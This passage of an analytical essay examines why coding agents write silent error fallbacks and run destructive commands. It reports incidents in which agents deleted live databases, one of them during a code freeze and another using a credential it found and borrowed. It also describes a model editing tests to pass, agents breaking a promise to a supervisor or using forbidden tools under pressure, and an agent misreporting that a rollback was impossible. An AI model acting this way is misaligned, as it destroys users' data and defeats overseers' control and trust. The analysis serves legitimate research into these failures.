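    except QueryTimeout:
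        orders = 0
```

This is probably the most dangerous of the four, because zero is an ordinary answer. The script deletes the account, finishes normally and leaves no trace of the timeout. But some fallbacks are acceptable. A shop can show its bestsellers when personal recommendations fail to load, provided that the program records the failure. Whether a fallback is acceptable depends on what the rest of the program will do with the substitute.

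### What people do in public code

Kery, Le Goues and Myers, in *Examining Programmer Practices for Locally Handling Exceptions* (2016), examined about 12 million `catch` blocks from nearly 8 million Java projects on GitHub, leaving out test code, where catching everything can be legitimate. Of these blocks, 12.4% were empty, another 10% only printed the error's trace, at least 10% only wrote to a log, and 5% only returned a value. More than a third of the handlers thus did nothing to resolve the failure, although logging is sometimes enough. Half of all values the handlers returned were `false` or `null`, which the calling code can easily mistake for an ordinary negative result.

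Over-broad catches were also common. Plain `Exception`, the type that covers nearly every failure, made up 26% of all caught exceptions. Kery and her coauthors read 50 of these handlers, and the most common situation was a program contacting a web server or a database.

Programmers don't always choose these habits deliberately. Java's compiler rejects a program that neither handles certain exceptions nor passes them on, and an empty catch block is the quickest way to get the program to compile. Eclipse, a popular Java editor, filled in a handler that printed the stack trace, and Kery and colleagues suspect that many programmers left it there. A model trained on this code would learn habits that came from the compiler and the editor along with those the programmers preferred.

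The projects ranged from student homework to large open-source systems, so the counts don't show how much of this beginners wrote, but they do show that a model could learn every bad pattern above from people. Two handlers from the same file were 65% similar on average, compared with 7% for handlers from unrelated projects, so a model can predict a file's next handler well by copying the existing ones.

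### Too few handlers or too many

The usual complaint about agents is nearly the opposite of the one about novices. The novices whom Shah and colleagues interviewed neglected exceptions until something forced them to write a handler. Python's compiler doesn't require handlers, so a beginner who neglects exceptions will mostly write code with no `try` blocks, which crashes as soon as something goes wrong. The AI researcher Karpathy (2025) described models as "mortally terrified of exceptions", even extremely unlikely ones. He illustrated this with a function for dividing one number by another, and readers mocked its excessive precautions.

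Goedecke makes a similar complaint about fallbacks in *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*. He writes that agents asked to group a wiki's pages by topic with a particular clustering algorithm usually add a simpler method, such as grouping the pages alphabetically, in case the algorithm fails. A programmer trying out the algorithm may then be testing the substitute without knowing it. Goedecke has seen this pattern in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot.

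The two complaints are compatible, because hiding a failure takes two steps. Let *c* be the share of risky operations for which the code catches exceptions, and *s* the share of those handlers that hide the failure. The share of possible failures that the program hides is then

c × s.

As a made-up example, suppose a beginner catches exceptions for 20% of risky operations and hides the failure in 60% of those handlers, while an agent catches them for 90% and hides the failure in 20%. The beginner's program hides 12% of possible failures and the agent's hides 18%, even though the agent's typical handler is much better. A study that counts only empty handlers would rank the agent ahead, but it would miss silent fallbacks, which can also lose users' data.

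Kery and colleagues examined only existing handlers, so their figures apply only to *s*. An agent that copied human code exactly should also have a *c* close to the human value, but nobody seems to have compared the two. A high *c* would be hard to attribute to beginners who neglect exceptions.

The error handling might still come from other people in the training data. One study that He and colleagues reviewed credited the robustness of generated code to input checks that the model had learned. Careful programmers write such checks, and so do teachers who want to demonstrate them. If an agent learned from careful programmers to check inputs, but didn't learn when a check is pointless, it would write code much like Karpathy's example. The error handling would then be a copied habit, but not one copied from novices.

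### How a test can reward a fallback

Karpathy and Goedecke both suspect that reinforcement learning causes this error handling. Karpathy said he didn't know what the labs were doing during this stage, and asked for better rewards when exceptions occur. Goedecke's "best guess" is that code with fallbacks succeeds more often in training, though he says a hidden instruction to the agent could be the cause instead. Neither ran an experiment, so the explanation is a conjecture.

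The logic behind it is sound under certain conditions. Suppose that training scores an attempt by running tests, and that an operation in the program fails with probability *q* during those tests. If the program lets the exception through, it fails the tests whenever the operation fails, so it passes with probability 1 − *q*. If it substitutes a default value, it fails only when the tests also notice that the value is wrong. Call the probability that they notice *v*. The advantage of the fallback is then

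(1 − qv) − (1 − q) = q(1 − v).

This is never negative, so a fallback can't lower the score in this setting. When *q* is 4% and *v* is 50%, the program that lets the exception through passes 96% of the time, and the one with the fallback passes 98% of the time.

Two percentage points may look harmless, but training can turn a small advantage into a large change in behavior. Some kinds of reinforcement learning include a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. If training reaches the best possible balance between score and penalty, the odds of a behavior with a score advantage of Δ grow by a factor of

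exp(Δ / β).

Suppose the model starts by hiding failures in 12.4% of its error handlers, the share of handlers that are empty in human-written Java code. With Δ = 0.02 and β = 0.01, the odds grow about sevenfold, and the share rises to 51%. The value of β is invented, and real training rarely reaches this balance, but the example shows how public code and reward could both be responsible for hidden failures.

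These conditions may not hold. If no operation fails during the tests, *q* is zero, the handler never runs, and the fallback gains nothing. If the tests always detect a wrong value, *v* is 1 and the advantage also disappears. Some tests require an exception, for instance by passing a negative price to a function and checking that it raises one. These tests penalize a program that returns a default. The effect on *c* and *s* therefore depends on the tasks and tests, which the developers of commercial agents mostly keep private.

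Reward can also encourage the habit when a person or model grades code by reading it, because the grader may prefer code that looks thorough, whether or not the extra handlers ever run. In that case, the grader's instructions would have to change, because better tests would not solve the problem.

### Handlers that no test runs

In one study of coding agents' pull requests, tests missed most of the error-handling code. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, ran the test suites of 44 open-source projects on 1,877 accepted pull requests from five agents and recorded which added lines the tests executed. The tests missed 86.0% of the lines the researchers classified as `try`-`catch` code in Java and 81.0% in Python. They also missed 67.5% of the lines that raise an exception in Java and 82.3% in Python.

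The Java figure is striking but is based on only 43 lines. The Python figure is based on 1,356, but tests missed most of the agents' Python code, including 63.1% of ordinary assignments. Tests therefore missed error handling moderately more often than other Python code. The classification also assigns each line to the innermost structure around it, so an assignment inside a handler seems to count as an assignment. The figures may therefore reflect whether tests triggered the handlers more than whether they covered all the code inside them.

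The study had no human comparison group, so its results don't show that agents test their error handlers less than people do. Programmers of all kinds find error paths awkward to test, because they have to cause failures such as a database timeout on purpose. The results also don't show whether the handlers were any good.

The findings of Dipongkor and colleagues complicate the reward explanation. If the tests used in training resemble the tests in the projects they studied, most handlers never run during scoring, so a silent fallback would be neither punished nor rewarded. Tests can reward fallbacks only if operations fail during training. That may happen often enough, since an agent's early attempts contain mistakes that an accepted pull request no longer has, and training environments may lack a network connection or a file that the code expects. But Dipongkor and colleagues studied finished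 work, so they can't show how often it happens.

The agents' own tests did little to close the gap. Among the Python pull requests that changed both the program and its tests, only 22.5% increased coverage of the new code beyond what the existing tests provided. Most of the others added tests that exercised different code.

A second comparison is between models' test scores and the general quality of their code. Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, had five models solve 4,442 Java tasks and searched the solutions for flaws with SonarQube, an analyzer that their employer, Sonar, sells. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 77% of the tests, and OpenCoder-8B, a much smaller open model, passed 60%. But Sonnet had more flaws per passed task, 2.11 compared with 1.45, and the researchers concluded that test scores are a poor guide to quality.

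This comparison is weaker than it sounds because the reported figure divides the flaws in all of a model's solutions, including failed ones, by an estimate of how many passed. Sonnet also wrote three times as much code as the smaller model and had fewer flaws per thousand lines, 19 compared with 32. The comparison supports the claim that code can pass its tests and still contain flaws, but it doesn't show that training on tests causes those flaws.

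### Two accounts of the same pull requests

The only figures here that compare agents' error handling with people's come from CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code review tool. Its *State of the AI vs. Human Code Generation Report* analyzed 470 open-source pull requests, but published accounts of the report contradict each other on error handling.

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025), the company's own summary, says that gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common in pull requests written with AI, which would mean that agents handle too little. It lists missing null checks (which make sure that a value exists before the program uses it), early returns and guardrails as examples. But according to Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, which CodeRabbit sponsored, the AI pull requests were almost twice as likely to check for errors as human ones.

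The company's summary is almost certainly right. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* also reports that gaps nearly doubled. The sponsored article puts its sentence in a list of problems it calls alarming, where extra error checking would not belong. It mentions the same null pointers and early returns as the summary, so somebody probably reversed the finding while rewording it. The article also wrongly describes the 470 pull requests as 470 repositories.

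Even the correct version is weak evidence about error handling. CodeRabbit sorted the pull requests by traces of AI tools, such as notes in commit messages, and treated the 150 without traces as human work, though some may have involved AI. It counted problems per pull request, not per line, so larger changes would have more problems even if their code were equally good. AI pull requests averaged 10.83 problems and human ones 6.45, a ratio of about 1.7. The ratio for error handling was only slightly higher, at nearly 2, which suggests that most of the difference is not specific to error handling. CodeRabbit also has a commercial interest in concluding that AI code needs more review.

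If the finding holds, it is harder to describe agents as uniformly too cautious. The complaint about excessive handlers could still be right, because the same agent can guard a division that can't fail and forget to check a customer record that may not exist. A model could have learned which checks look professional without learning where a program is likely to break.

### Models that follow the grader

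The closest experimental evidence on reward concerns a related question, whether reinforcement learning teaches models to do what they believe a grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, copies saved at successive points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

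The researchers changed what each checkpoint believed by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and news articles. One set might describe how OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one coding style while users prefer the other. They fine-tuned a second copy of the checkpoint on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how models behave, so the model had no behavior to imitate. The researchers had to give the grader and another party opposing preferences because in early trials a model that learned one party's preference often assumed that others shared it.

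One of the three styles was error handling. The "defensive" option catches specific exceptions and returns a fallback, and the "offensive" option lets the program fail at once. The other two were the choice between single and double quotation marks and the choice between two ways of building a list. For each style, the researchers measured how far the model sided with the grader. Let *R*₁ be how often the model uses a style when it believes the grader wants it and the other party doesn't, and *R*₂ how often it does so when the preferences are reversed. The gap is

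log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂)).

A gap of zero means swapping the preferences makes no difference, and a positive gap means the model favors the grader. The gap, averaged over the three styles and 14 coding evaluations, rose between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader was paired with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gaps for pairs without the grader changed much less.

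The same method found a larger effect for honesty. In one task, a model could get the access it needed only by promising a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, it broke the promise 87% of the time. With the beliefs reversed, it broke the promise 9% of the time. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. By the formula, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 at the early checkpoint to 4.2 at the late one.

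The experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning taught o3 to write fallbacks. The gap measures how much a style depends on beliefs about the grader, in either direction, so a model with a large gap would write fewer `try` blocks if it believed that the grader wanted programs to fail at once. The published trend also averages error handling with quotation marks and lists. It was weakest on ordinary programming exercises that the model solved as an agent, where the estimated probability that the gap had grown was only 60% to 81%, depending on the other party.

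The appendices contain more direct evidence about how often models write `try` blocks. On short Python tasks, before any of the invented documents were introduced, o3's rate of using them was similarly close to one end of the scale at all four checkpoints. If reward steadily increased the habit, one would expect the rate to rise. The lack of a clear rise is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because the earliest checkpoint had already gone through some reinforcement learning and a rate near either end of the scale can hide a real change.

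In the task with the broken promise, the open model Kimi K2.5 almost never wrote a `try` block, and neither did a version that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained with rewards for passing unit tests. That version had learned to cheat by editing the tests, which may have been an easier way to pass than writing defensive code. So rewarding a model for passing tests doesn't always lead it to write defensive code. Højmark and colleagues measured both rates after fine-tuning the models on the invented documents, so the rates may differ somewhat from the models' usual behavior.

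Cheating and pleasing the grader did seem to go together. Redwood had trained a version of another open model, gpt-oss-120b, in the same way, and on short Python tasks its error handling depended on the grader's supposed preference much more than the original's did. This suggests a second form of the reward explanation, in which the model writes fallbacks because it predicts that the grader will like them, even if they never helped it pass a test.

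### What each explanation predicts

Imitation, reward for passing tests and a wish to please the grader can all produce the same silent fallback in a finished agent, but each implies different behavior at earlier stages of training.

| | After pretraining only | After supervised fine-tuning | During reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of authors | Handles errors about as people do in similar files | Moves toward the habits in the demonstrations | No steady change |
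| Reward for passing tests | Same as above | Same as above | More fallbacks, if operations fail and tests miss wrong values |
| Pleasing the grader | Beliefs about a grader matter little | Beliefs about a grader still matter little | Error handling increasingly follows what the model believes the grader wants |

The first column is the easiest to test, but apparently no one has tested it. Researchers could have a purely pretrained model complete Java files, then compare the share of its handlers that are empty with the 12.4% in human code. They would have to sample at a temperature of 1 to avoid exaggerating common handlers. If the share matched but the model wrote far more `try` blocks than people do, that would be evidence against simple imitation.

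The second column has more evidence, including the result from Improta and colleagues, but little of it concerns exceptions. The study that removed empty exception handlers from training data also changed other things. A better-controlled experiment would remove only the empty handlers, then count both empty handlers and silent fallbacks in the model's output, in case the model replaces one with the other.

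For the third column, Højmark and colleagues tested the prediction about pleasing the grader and found support for it, though only in one training run and mostly on short tasks. They tested the prediction about fallbacks only in passing and found little support for it. A proper test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks. For one copy, the tests would also make database queries fail and penalize any program that continued without reporting the failure. If models learn to write fallbacks because tests miss silent failures, fallbacks should become more common only in the copy trained without this penalty.

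The location of the handlers would also help distinguish the two explanations. Reward for passing tests should add handlers mainly around operations that failed during training, such as network requests. Imitation should add them wherever people usually do, which includes network requests, since Kery and colleagues often found broad handlers there. The predictions differ more for operations that people rarely guard, such as adding two numbers.

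All of these tests are becoming harder to run because agents' code now enters the training data for new models. If reinforcement learning taught one generation of agents to write silent fallbacks, the next can learn them in pretraining from public repositories, or in fine-tuning from an older model's demonstrations. A new model that writes fallbacks before any reinforcement learning could then be copying a habit that an earlier model learned through reward. To tell whether the habit came from human code or from reward, researchers would need a model whose training data ends before agents wrote much public code.

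## Risky commands and what pressure changes

A destructive command does its damage immediately, whereas a hidden error may not do any for weeks. Between July 2025 and September 2026, four people reported that coding agents had deleted their live data and gave enough detail to reconstruct much of what happened.

Each case has four plausible causes. The agent may have repeated a quick fix that people often use. It may have been wrong about which data its command would affect. Reinforcement learning may have made it too focused on finishing the task. Someone may also have given it more access than the task needed, which would explain why the command worked but not why the agent ran it.

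### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a platform where users describe what they want and an agent writes the software. He had ordered a "code and action freeze", and the agent had instructions to change nothing without his explicit permission. It still deleted his live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported.

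When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked when database queries returned nothing, and had then run unauthorized commands. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes it as saying it "panicked instead of thinking". Neither article gives the exact command or explains what the queries were for, so we can't compare the command with the fixes people post online.

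The agent's explanation is weak evidence. It also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state, but the rollback worked, according to his post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). A reader's comment below the Tom's Hardware article suggests that the training text contains plenty of excuses for failure, and that a model that has to give a reason can produce a common one. "I panicked" is what a nervous junior engineer might write after an accident, so the agent may have been imitating people when it confessed, even if it wasn't when it deleted the database.

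SFist (2025) quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as writing that the agent, while "in development", had deleted data from the production database, which holds live data. Replit then began to separate development and production databases automatically. Before then, an agent doing development work could evidently reach live data, so excessive access was part of the cause. The agent may also have mistaken the live data for test data. The agent had been told about the freeze, but the freeze was only an instruction, and Lemkin complained that he had no way to enforce it.

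### PocketOS and the borrowed token

PocketOS makes reservation software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, describes an incident that he dates to April 24, 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, running in the coding tool Cursor, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.

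To do this, the agent needed an API token, a kind of password for programs. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that it also permitted deletions. The agent then sent a single request containing the command `volumeDelete`, which deleted the production database within nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too. The newest usable backup was three months old, and the next morning people came to collect cars for which the rental companies had no records. PocketOS eventually recovered the data, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*.

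Afterward, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether the two environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. The Verge advises caution about the parts of the story that come from the agent. If its explanation is true, the agent acted on a guess, much like the GitLab engineer who deleted a directory on the wrong machine.

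The agent also wrote that it had broken a rule against running destructive commands unless the user asks for them. But the rule it quoted mentions only commands in Git, the tool that records a project's history, so taken literally it doesn't apply to storage volumes.

A wrong belief about the volume doesn't explain why the agent went looking for a token. Goal pursuit fits that step better, since the agent treated its lack of access as one more obstacle. Reinforcement learning could have strengthened this tendency. But people also borrow credentials to get past obstacles, so the agent could have learned to do this from them.

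TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane emphasized the surrounding systems more than the model's decisions. If the token had worked only for domains, Railway would have refused the same request.

### A live database used as scratch space

The incident most like the migration example happened in July 2026. A developer reworking a personal website connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database, with permission to run commands and repair its structure. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the loss to July 28. One of the reports it collects gives early August, which can't be right because articles about the case appeared on July 30.

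The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in the database management tool Prisma. The command can erase data, although its name suggests that it only makes a comparison. To work out what structure a set of migrations produces, Prisma wipes a disposable "shadow database" without asking, then replays the migrations in it. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database to use as the shadow database.

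Prisma reset all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated set of migrations. The site lost its user records, reviews, ratings and nearly 130 entries about software tools, according to Antipov's (2026) article on the Russian site SecurityLab, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. Two tables disappeared entirely because the old migrations didn't include them. The agent noticed the damage within minutes and reported that it was to blame. The developer recovered part of the content from backups and other sources.

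Antipov mentions no deadline, obstacle or warning before the command, so goal pursuit explains little here. The agent probably did not mean to delete anything. It either didn't know what Prisma does to a shadow database or confused the live database with a disposable one.

People may make the same mistake. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on Prisma's blog, points out that Prisma's documentation warns users not to give the main and shadow databases the same address. A model would produce the same command whether it had learned the error from someone's configuration file or had filled in a required setting with the only database address it had.

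The developer complained on Reddit that "dumb" older models had never wiped the database. But the developer didn't mention in the post whether those models had worked on the same task with the same access, so we can't tell whether the comparison is meaningful.

### A test copy full of links

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software that analyzes historical stock options. The agent was to copy the relevant files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. It completed ten of eleven jobs without trouble, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The last job was to rebuild the "mirror", the copy used for testing.

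The existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a replacement that would delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. These led to the live project, and the script followed them. Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that the script deleted 7,332 files from the old mirror and 48,218 from the live project.

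The script also destroyed the Git history stored on the machine, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that all of this comes from the developer's own account, in a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Antipov adds that no one has independently confirmed how much was lost.

The agent had to replace the mirror and leave everything else alone, and the script was probably an attempt to do both. The best explanation for the loss is that the agent was wrong about the folders. The blocked path may have contributed, because it led the agent to replace an existing script with a new one. A careful engineer might have started with a dry run, which lists the files a script would delete without deleting them. Here it would have listed more than seven times as many files as the mirror contained. The real deletion removed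 over 500 files a second and finished in 103 seconds, so the developer had little chance to stop it.

### What these cases can establish

The PocketOS case and both later ones are consistent with a wrong belief about what a command would affect, which may also explain the Replit case. Excessive access contributed to all four. But somebody had to notice and publish these cases, so we can't tell from them how often agents behave this way.

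A larger collection has the same problem. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker being involved. The number of such cases that become public is roughly

N × a × p × r,

where *N* is the number of agent sessions, *a* is the share in which an agent attempts a destructive command without good reason, *p* is the share of those attempts that succeed, and *r* is the share of the resulting losses that someone reports. The model's training mainly affects *a*. If more people use agents, or connect them to live databases, losses will rise even if the agents' judgment stays the same. For the same reason, the fact that Claude models were involved in three of the four cases doesn't show that they are riskier than others.

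The remedies don't show the cause either. Replit separated its databases. Crane wants tokens that work only for particular actions and confirmations that an agent can't complete on its own. These measures mainly lower *p*, so they would reduce losses whatever led the agent to run the command. A company could prevent nearly all such losses and still have an agent with poor judgment.

To separate the causes, researchers would have to recreate an incident and change one thing at a time. The PocketOS case would suit this well because Crane describes it in detail.

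| Change | Cause it tests | Expected result if that cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent that staging and production share the volume | Wrong belief | It leaves the volume alone |
| Use a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning | Goal pursuit strengthened by reward | It looks for another token less often |
| Retrain the model without examples of people deleting a resource to fix a fault | Copied quick fix | It tries deletion less often |
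| Limit the token to web domains | Excessive access | It still sends the request, but Railway refuses |

The third test would be the most expensive and is the only one that deals directly with what the agent learned from people. Its result still would not show whether those people were beginners.

### Where a forced command might come from

Madden describes how error messages can lead an agent to force a failed migration, a simpler possible explanation than the agent having learned to do so from people. When some database commands would destroy data and no person is at the keyboard, they stop with an error message that includes instructions for bypassing the protection. One such message gives the option `--accept-data-loss` as the way to ignore the warnings. Madden argues that an agent follows these instructions because its goal is for the command to finish without an error.

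Madden applies this to an incident in which a request to change one field ended with 87 deleted tables. The project's settings pointed to the production database, and the tool didn't check. Prisma has a commercial reason to blame tools, because the article promotes a new version that has no reset command. But he also blames Prisma's older versions, which suggested wiping a database when they could not handle its state, and people followed this advice before agents did.

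A coding agent can read a tool's bad advice in the terminal during a task. It may also have learned the advice in pretraining, from forum pages where one person posts the error message and another recommends the option mentioned in it.

The research on forum answers supports the second route only indirectly. Studies of Stack Overflow by Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues, and by Chen and colleagues, found that flawed answers are common and often popular. But they covered misused programming interfaces and insecure code, so they don't show how many answers recommend a command that deletes data, or how often models repeat that advice.

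A destructive command in a forum answer may also be good advice. Many people who post about a failed migration are probably working on a throwaway database on their own computer, where starting again is the quickest solution. They know that the data doesn't matter, so they may not bother to mention it. Let *d* be the share of recorded failures that involve throwaway databases, and let *w*ₜ and *w*ₗ be how often people wipe throwaway and live databases after such a failure. If the text gives no clue about which kind of database it is, a model that imitates these people will wipe it with probability

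d · wₜ + (1 − d) · wₗ.

Suppose that 90% of the recorded failures involve throwaway databases, and that experts wipe those 60% of the time but live ones only 2% of the time. If the records don't show which kind of database was involved, a model trained on them will wipe the database about 54% of the time, even when it is live. This invented example shows that a model can learn a dangerous habit entirely from experts who acted sensibly. Removing beginners from the data would not help, but stating in each record what kind of database the person was working on might.

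An experiment could test both ideas by varying the error message and the description of the database. If agents often use the forcing option when the message doesn't mention it, they must have learned it in training. If they rarely use it once the context identifies the database as live, they mainly lacked information.

### Raising the pressure step by step

None of the incidents has a version without pressure for comparison. Experiments can provide one by keeping the task the same and changing the pressure. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) does this by combining each of 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure, making 5,874 tasks. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gaining resources).

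In each scenario, the agent can finish its task with either of two tools, which supposedly achieve the same result. One is safe, while the instructions forbid the other and describe the harm it would cause. The tools are simulated, so no real harm is possible. In one cybersecurity scenario, the forbidden tool is called `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access`, which suggests that it gives the agent extra permissions to read a log.

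The safe tool never works. Whenever the agent calls it correctly, it returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, not in its request. The agent first gets up to 12 turns with no added pressure. If it doesn't use the forbidden tool, it receives a message that raises the pressure and has up to 12 more turns. This can happen up to 12 times, so a full run has 13 rounds and up to 156 turns. The agent remembers everything from earlier rounds.

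Time pressure increases as the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour, the expected losses grow, and supervisors ask for progress more often. The first messages are automated notices, and the last come from executives or board members. Other kinds of pressure involve money, scarce computing resources and threats to replace the agent. Two others are closer to temptation: an offer of more influence and a suggestion that nobody will review what the agent does.

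The researchers counted the share of scenarios in which a model used the forbidden tool at least once.

| Model | Pressure | Name of the forbidden tool | Scenarios with misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | None | Sounds harmful | 2.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | None | Sounds harmful | 57.8% |
| Average of all tested models | Up to the highest level | Sounds harmful | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Up to the highest level | Sounds harmful | 79.0% |
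| o4-mini | Up to the highest level | Sounds harmful | 15.8% |
| o4-mini | Up to the highest level | Sounds harmless | 59.3% |

Sehwag and colleagues conclude that pressure greatly weakens safe behavior and report that misuse often begins as soon as the pressure does. When asked, the models identified the forbidden tools as unsafe more than 99% of the time on average. A lack of information therefore can't explain most of the misuse, which makes these cases quite different from the July database loss.

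Giving the tools harmless-sounding names nearly quadrupled o4-mini's rate of misuse across all scenarios. For example, the researchers renamed the log-access tool to `enable_direct_log_access_mode` but kept its description and the warnings about it the same. Real commands often have harmless-sounding names too. `prisma migrate diff` contains no word like "delete" or "force", so an agent that relies on such words might give it less thought than `volumeDelete`.

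### Pressure or repeated opportunity

The comparison between no pressure and maximum pressure is less clean than it looks. A model under no pressure has one round in which to misuse the tool, while a model in the full experiment has up to 13. If its chance of misuse in each round is *h* and never changes, its chance of misusing the tool at least once in 13 rounds is

1 − (1 − h)¹³.

Even if the messages had no effect, a constant chance of *h* = 2.2% per round would give o3 a total of about 25%. A constant 4.8% would give the overall average of 46.9%, and 11.3% would give Gemini 2.5 Pro's 79.0%.

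This calculation may exaggerate the problem. If o3 always misuses the tool in the same few scenarios and never in the others, more rounds will not lead to misuse in more scenarios. Misuse also often begins with the first pressure message, which suggests that the messages matter, because a constant chance of misuse would spread it more evenly over the rounds. But the size of their effect is unclear. A better control would use the same 13 rounds and replace the pressure messages with neutral ones, such as a request to continue.

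The safe tool already fails in the first round, and the agent may try it several times, yet o3 almost never turned to the forbidden tool in that round. A few failures were apparently not enough to make it do so. In later rounds, failures and messages accumulate together, so the design can't separate their effects.

The experiment also leaves little room for good judgment. The agent can write messages, but the system only acknowledges them, so asking a person for help doesn't help. It can abandon the task, but the next pressure message follows anyway. In the migration example, explaining the problem and waiting would have been the right thing to do. In the experiment, the agent would have to keep doing that for 13 rounds to avoid a bad score, although a real supervisor would probably have answered long before then.

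Language models also wrote and checked the scenarios. The researchers then tested two of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and it is hard to say whether their involvement helped or hurt their results. Human reviewers also examined the scenarios, and the researchers removed the ones they found incoherent.

A model's general ability had little to do with its tendency to use forbidden tools, much as expertise doesn't guarantee care among programmers. This may be the most interesting result for the author-expertise hypothesis. But the experiment didn't vary whose work the models had learned from, so it can't show whether a model trained on beginners' work would give in to pressure more easily.

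### Pressure before and after later training

A model could learn to take shortcuts under pressure just by predicting what people write. Kuutila and colleagues reported that people in a hurry often check less, and a model trained on records of rushed work might associate deadlines with skipped checks. Reinforcement learning that rewards only finished tasks could have a similar effect.

The models in the table above had all been trained further after pretraining, so their results can't separate these explanations. A base model, which has only been pretrained, would be a useful comparison. Researchers could give it the record of a terminal session in which a migration fails, with or without a note about an approaching release, and count how often it continues the session with the forcing option. They could repeat the test with copies of the same model from later stages of training.

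Researchers should compare how pressure affects the base and trained models, as well as their overall rates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the base model forces the migration 10% of the time in the calm version and 20% under pressure. After later training, the rates are 2% and 15%. The trained model is safer in both conditions, but pressure multiplies its odds of forcing the migration by about 8.6, compared with 2.25 for the base model. Human text would then account for some sensitivity to pressure, and later training would have added to it.

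The test has practical problems. Base models don't reliably behave like agents, so the researchers would have to present the situation as a document to continue, and use the same format with the trained models for a fair comparison. Terminal records may rarely mention deadlines, so a base model might ignore the note because it has seen too few examples, even if people do behave differently under pressure.

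Agents' own descriptions of their state are little help here. The Replit agent said it had panicked, but it could have learned to say that from the same kind of human text that might have taught it to act rashly. Researchers could learn more by measuring a language model's internal states. They could compare its states on desperate and calm passages, as Karvonen did for strong and weak play in chess, then check whether the difference appears before a destructive command and whether removing it makes the command less likely.

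A positive result would show that something like desperation influences what the model does. It wouldn't show whose writing the model learned this from, because skilled people also write about desperate situations, as GitLab did in its postmortem.

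## Fine-tuning on expert demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations lets a developer choose whose work a model imitates after it has been pretrained on code and forum posts. It is the most obvious remedy for novice habits, and it raises scores on coding tasks. It is less clear whether it teaches an agent to check before running a risky command, or to stop and ask. In most of the research, the "expert" is a stronger model and the main result is the number of tasks completed.

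### From an expert's session to training data

The developer chooses tasks, finds people or models that can do them, and records each command, the reasoning behind it and its output. A filter removes poor recordings. The model being trained then learns to predict the expert's next step from everything before it.

In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) followed this procedure on a small scale. Four doctoral students in computer science worked through 78 software and research tasks, with GPT-5 acting as the agent. Sixty came from the work of professional developers and researchers, and GPT-5 derived the other 18 from GitHub pull requests. The students kept recording attempts at each task until one succeeded. The recordings averaged about 42,000 tokens, and the longest had 152,000.

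The training penalty has the same form as in pretraining, but the sum usually covers only the tokens that the expert wrote:

−Σ log p(expert's next token | task, earlier steps and their output).

The model reads the terminal's output as context but doesn't learn to write it.

A recording can preserve what finished patches and repository snapshots leave out, such as the engineer's checks and her decision not to force the migration. If she decided the migration had to wait for an answer from the shop's owner, there would be no patch.

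Filtering can remove examples of expert judgment from the training data. Developers often keep only the runs that pass the task's tests, and a run in which the expert rightly stopped to ask a question would fail them. Recording attempts until one succeeds has the same effect. The recorded reasoning may also have been rewritten. *MindForge* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a teacher model's reasoning where the teacher misused a tool, but leaves the commands unchanged. This makes the record more coherent, but a model trained on it learns from explanations that the teacher never gave.

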